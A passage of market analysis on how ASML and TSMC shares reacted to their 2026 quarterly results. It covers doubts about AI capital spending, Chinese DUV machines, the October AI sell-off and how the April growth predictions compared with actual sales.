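ASML's shares are a better test of the immediate reaction to TSMC's call because Amsterdam opened an hour after the call began. ASML closed at roughly €1,555 on 15 July. On the 16th it bought back shares at an average of €1,576.35, about 1% more, so there was no immediate rush to sell TSMC's most important supplier. However, a fall late in the day would not show in that average, and the average price ASML paid on the 17th was 3.1% lower.

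The following Tuesday, 21 July, Applied Materials shares rose 7.7% in the morning. Barchart (2026) attributed the gain partly to TSMC's plan to raise chip prices by up to 10% from 2027. It added that the $100 billion Arizona expansion, which commentators had used to explain the previous Thursday's fall, showed how much equipment TSMC would need.

Suppliers probably fell because investors were selling chip shares in general. Some of those investors may have doubted that AI spending would last, which would hurt suppliers most. In April, by contrast, two of TSMC's Taiwanese suppliers gained 6% and 10% on the second trading day after its results. Worry about the whole chain of AI spending is therefore a more plausible explanation for July than for April, while dislike of TSMC's own costs explains less of the July fall.

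Another worry in April was that TSMC would not use the shortage to charge more. The planned price rise of up to 10% would recover much of the higher cost of equipment and overseas factories, if customers accepted it.

### Doubts about returns on AI spending

Alphabet reported its results on 22 July. Its cloud revenue had grown 82% from a year earlier, compared with 63% in the first quarter, and its quarterly profit was the largest any company had ever reported. It also raised its forecast for 2026 capex to as much as $205 billion, after spending $91 billion in 2025, and said 2027 would be higher still. *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares then had their worst day of the year. In April, they had risen 7% after the company raised its spending plan.

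Investors had therefore become less willing to accept higher spending, even from a company with fast-growing AI income. The rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, and called the eventual return "unclear". The companies would need $157 billion a year in extra income to recover the 2026 spending over five years.

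Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a related argument in an interview that Vested Finance quoted. He wanted to see profit margins rise outside the seven largest American technology companies. Businesses have little reason to keep paying more for AI if it does not make them more profitable.

Two pieces of news from China on Monday 27 July added to the selling. The memory maker CXMT rose 466% on its first day of trading in Shanghai, after raising $8.6 billion that it could use to compete with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The technology site The Information reported that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines. ASML fell 8.4% while the STOXX 600 was flat, according to Lakshmi, Agarwal and P's *European shares steady as tech weakness offsets US-Iran optimism*.

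Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, told Roytburg that the Chinese machines made little difference, because Chinese chipmakers had been able to buy DUV machines for years and were held back by their lack of EUV. This is a good answer to worries about competition from Chinese chips, but it does not help ASML, which was selling many of those DUV machines.

China still accounted for about 20% of ASML's sales, or €8.8 billion at the midpoint of the July forecast. If it provided the same share of profits, a permanent loss of about two-fifths of ASML's Chinese business would justify an 8.4% fall in the shares. That loss could happen if the Chinese machines worked well and ASML could not sell the same capacity elsewhere. A first production run does not prove either condition, and in July ASML had more demand than it could meet.

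The report also does not explain why BE Semiconductor fell 9.7% and ASM International 7.1% that day. Both are Dutch equipment makers, but neither makes lithography machines. Investors were evidently selling the whole group.

On Tuesday South Korea's main share index fell nearly 11% and the Philadelphia index as much as 6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, called the panic "indiscriminate". Reports that Nvidia would guarantee some of its customers' financing also worried investors. Luria thought the guarantee would help those customers borrow more cheaply, and did not think Nvidia expected to pay out on it. But a guarantee makes loans cheaper only because Nvidia takes on some of the lenders' risk. If AI income disappointed, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover customers' debts at the same time.

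Bryson's main evidence against a slowdown was the price of memory. Contract prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, were rising by 20% to 30% that month, and Google and Meta had signed five-year contracts that fixed prices and volumes. He said prices for immediate delivery would react at once if the hyperscalers cut their orders. This evidence makes an unannounced cut in July very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because by then the new factories could be producing and investors would know more about AI income.

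Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo also thought traders were overreacting. After the fall, chip shares cost nearly 19 times expected earnings, and Kwon calculated that investors were expecting earnings to grow by 28%, compared with almost 70% at the time. Chip companies' growth could therefore slow considerably without disappointing investors.

ASML's shares reached their low the next day, 29 July. By 14 August they were trading at €1,596.57, 16% above the low and 3% above their price the day before the July results. The quick recovery fits Luria's view better than the view that investors had learned something lasting about AI demand.

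### The October results

ASML reported third-quarter sales of €11.66 billion on 14 October, near the top of its forecast range and 55% above the €7.5 billion of a year earlier (ASML, 2025). Net profit was €4.96 billion. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) called this well above expectations and reported that Fouquet credited surprisingly strong upgrades. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) put the gross margin at 57.5%, up from 53.0% in the first quarter.

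ASML forecast fourth-quarter sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion and a gross margin of about 57%. Analysts had expected €14.19 billion and 55.4%. The midpoints of ASML's forecast implied 7% more gross profit than the analysts' figures did. In April, its forecast for the next quarter had implied 6% less gross profit than expected.

ASML warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 and said it was studying a further expansion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reported that some customers were already discussing orders for 2029 and even 2030. In April, ASML had refused to discuss 2028 because it was too far away.

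ASML's shares fell anyway, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). One possible reason, as in April, is that the new sales forecast was only slightly above what analysts already expected. ASML raised the bottom of its annual forecast from €43 billion to €44 billion and left the top at €45 billion, which put the midpoint at €44.5 billion. That was only about 1% above the €43.9 billion reached by adding analysts' fourth-quarter estimate to the sales already reported.

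The other likely reason, unrelated to ASML's results, was a sell-off in AI shares that began that Wednesday after a post on X about the debts of the AI cloud company CoreWeave. *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026) described how the selling spread to companies like CoreWeave and then to the chipmakers that supply them.

TSMC reported the next day. Revenue was $46.36 billion, above the top of the company's forecast range and 2% above the $45.4 billion analysts expected. Net profit was $23.57 billion, up 69% from a year earlier and also about 2% above forecasts. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory and was installing equipment, with mass production due in the third quarter of 2027. It also told investors it planned to increase capital spending significantly.

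Its shares fell 2%. Samsung and SK Hynix lost more than 8%, and Intel was down 6.6% at one point. Chip shares recovered some of their losses after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg that CoreWeave could raise money more cheaply than before. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, so Huang had an interest in calming investors, but they can check whether CoreWeave's borrowing costs have fallen.

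The October fall is better evidence of worry about an AI bubble than the April falls were. It began with a question about whether a company that borrows to buy AI chips could manage its debts. If such companies can't, the boom in chip orders could end. TSMC fell much less than Samsung or SK Hynix, which suggests its own results had helped limit its fall.

The table compares the three rounds. Share price moves are for ASML's Amsterdam listing and TSMC's New York listing, and the last column measures the move from the price just before the results.

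| | Profit against consensus | Forecast for 2026 | First-day move | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, April | +8% | €36.5 billion to €38 billion at the midpoint | −4.2% | +20% after three months |
| TSMC, April | +5% | "Close to 30%" growth to "above 30%" | −3.1% | +6% after three months |
| ASML, July | +11% | €38 billion to €44 billion at the midpoint | Flat | +3% after one month |
| TSMC, July | +13%, or +4% without the one-off gain | "Above 30%" growth to "slightly above 40%" | More than −2% | — |
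| ASML, October | Well above | €44 billion to €44.5 billion at the midpoint | Down | — |
| TSMC, October | +2% | — | −2% | — |

Profits beat the consensus all six times, but the shares never ended the first day clearly higher. The size of the surprise seems to have mattered little. ASML's July forecast was far above expectations, but the resulting gain in its shares lasted only a few hours.

### How the April predictions turned out

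The claim that growth was peaking can now be checked against actual sales. These are growth rates from a year earlier, in euros for ASML and dollars for TSMC:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter, implied by forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 13% | 21% | 55% | 51% |
| TSMC | 41% | 34% | 40% | 45% |

TSMC's third-quarter figure is a comparison with the $33.10 billion in revenue it reported a year earlier (TSMC, 2025). Its fourth-quarter figure is based on growth of exactly 40% for the year, the lowest rate consistent with its July forecast.

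TSMC's growth slowed in the second quarter, as its April forecast had implied, but then picked up. The April forecast had put second-half growth at 25% or more, while the July forecast and third-quarter results put it at about 43%. The midpoint of ASML's April forecast implied second-half growth of 19%, and the top of the range implied 31%. ASML is now heading for 53%.

Rao's growth estimates, written for Leverage Shares in late April, were much too low. Rao expected TSMC to grow by around 20% in 2026 and ASML to grow at about half its 2025 rate, or 7% to 8%. ASML's October forecast implies growth of about 36%.

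UBS was also too cautious when it argued before the April results that tight supply would limit how far TSMC could exceed forecasts in 2026. TSMC got more chips out of its existing factories, partly by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving some work between production lines.

Growth may still peak soon. ASML's implied growth for the fourth quarter is slightly below the third quarter's, and if it makes 30% more machines in 2027 as planned, it would struggle to grow 36% again without higher prices or more income from upgrades. Even then, the April argument that growth was near its peak would have been several quarters early.

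Hyperscalers have also kept spending, despite doubts that they would. Alphabet's spending plan for 2026 rose from a maximum of $185 billion early in the year to $190 billion in April and $205 billion in July. If Moody's forecast is right, the six largest companies will spend about 27% more in 2027 than in 2026, whereas the four largest had planned a 77% rise for 2026. The groups are not identical, but the slowdown is too large for that to explain much of it. Slower growth in spending could hurt ASML even if the total never falls.

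The evidence so far better supports those who worried about what the boom would cost TSMC. Its capex is growing faster than its sales, its free cash flow fell in the second quarter, and it responded by planning to raise prices. Even so, its gross margin was slightly higher in the third quarter than in the first.

Zerohedge warned in April that shares across the chip industry could fail to rise on good results, as ASML's and TSMC's had. It was wrong about the following weeks, when Intel's shares jumped after its forecast and the Philadelphia index kept climbing. The warning fits July much better, when Samsung's shares fell after it reported a 19-fold rise in profit. But an investor who sold ASML shares on 17 April because of the warning could not have bought them back for less at July's average prices, even on the worst day of the sell-off.

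The MATCH Act still threatened ASML's sales in China in early December, though it had not become law. The amount at stake had grown with ASML's expected sales for 2026, 20% of which was €7.3 billion in January and €8.9 billion by October.
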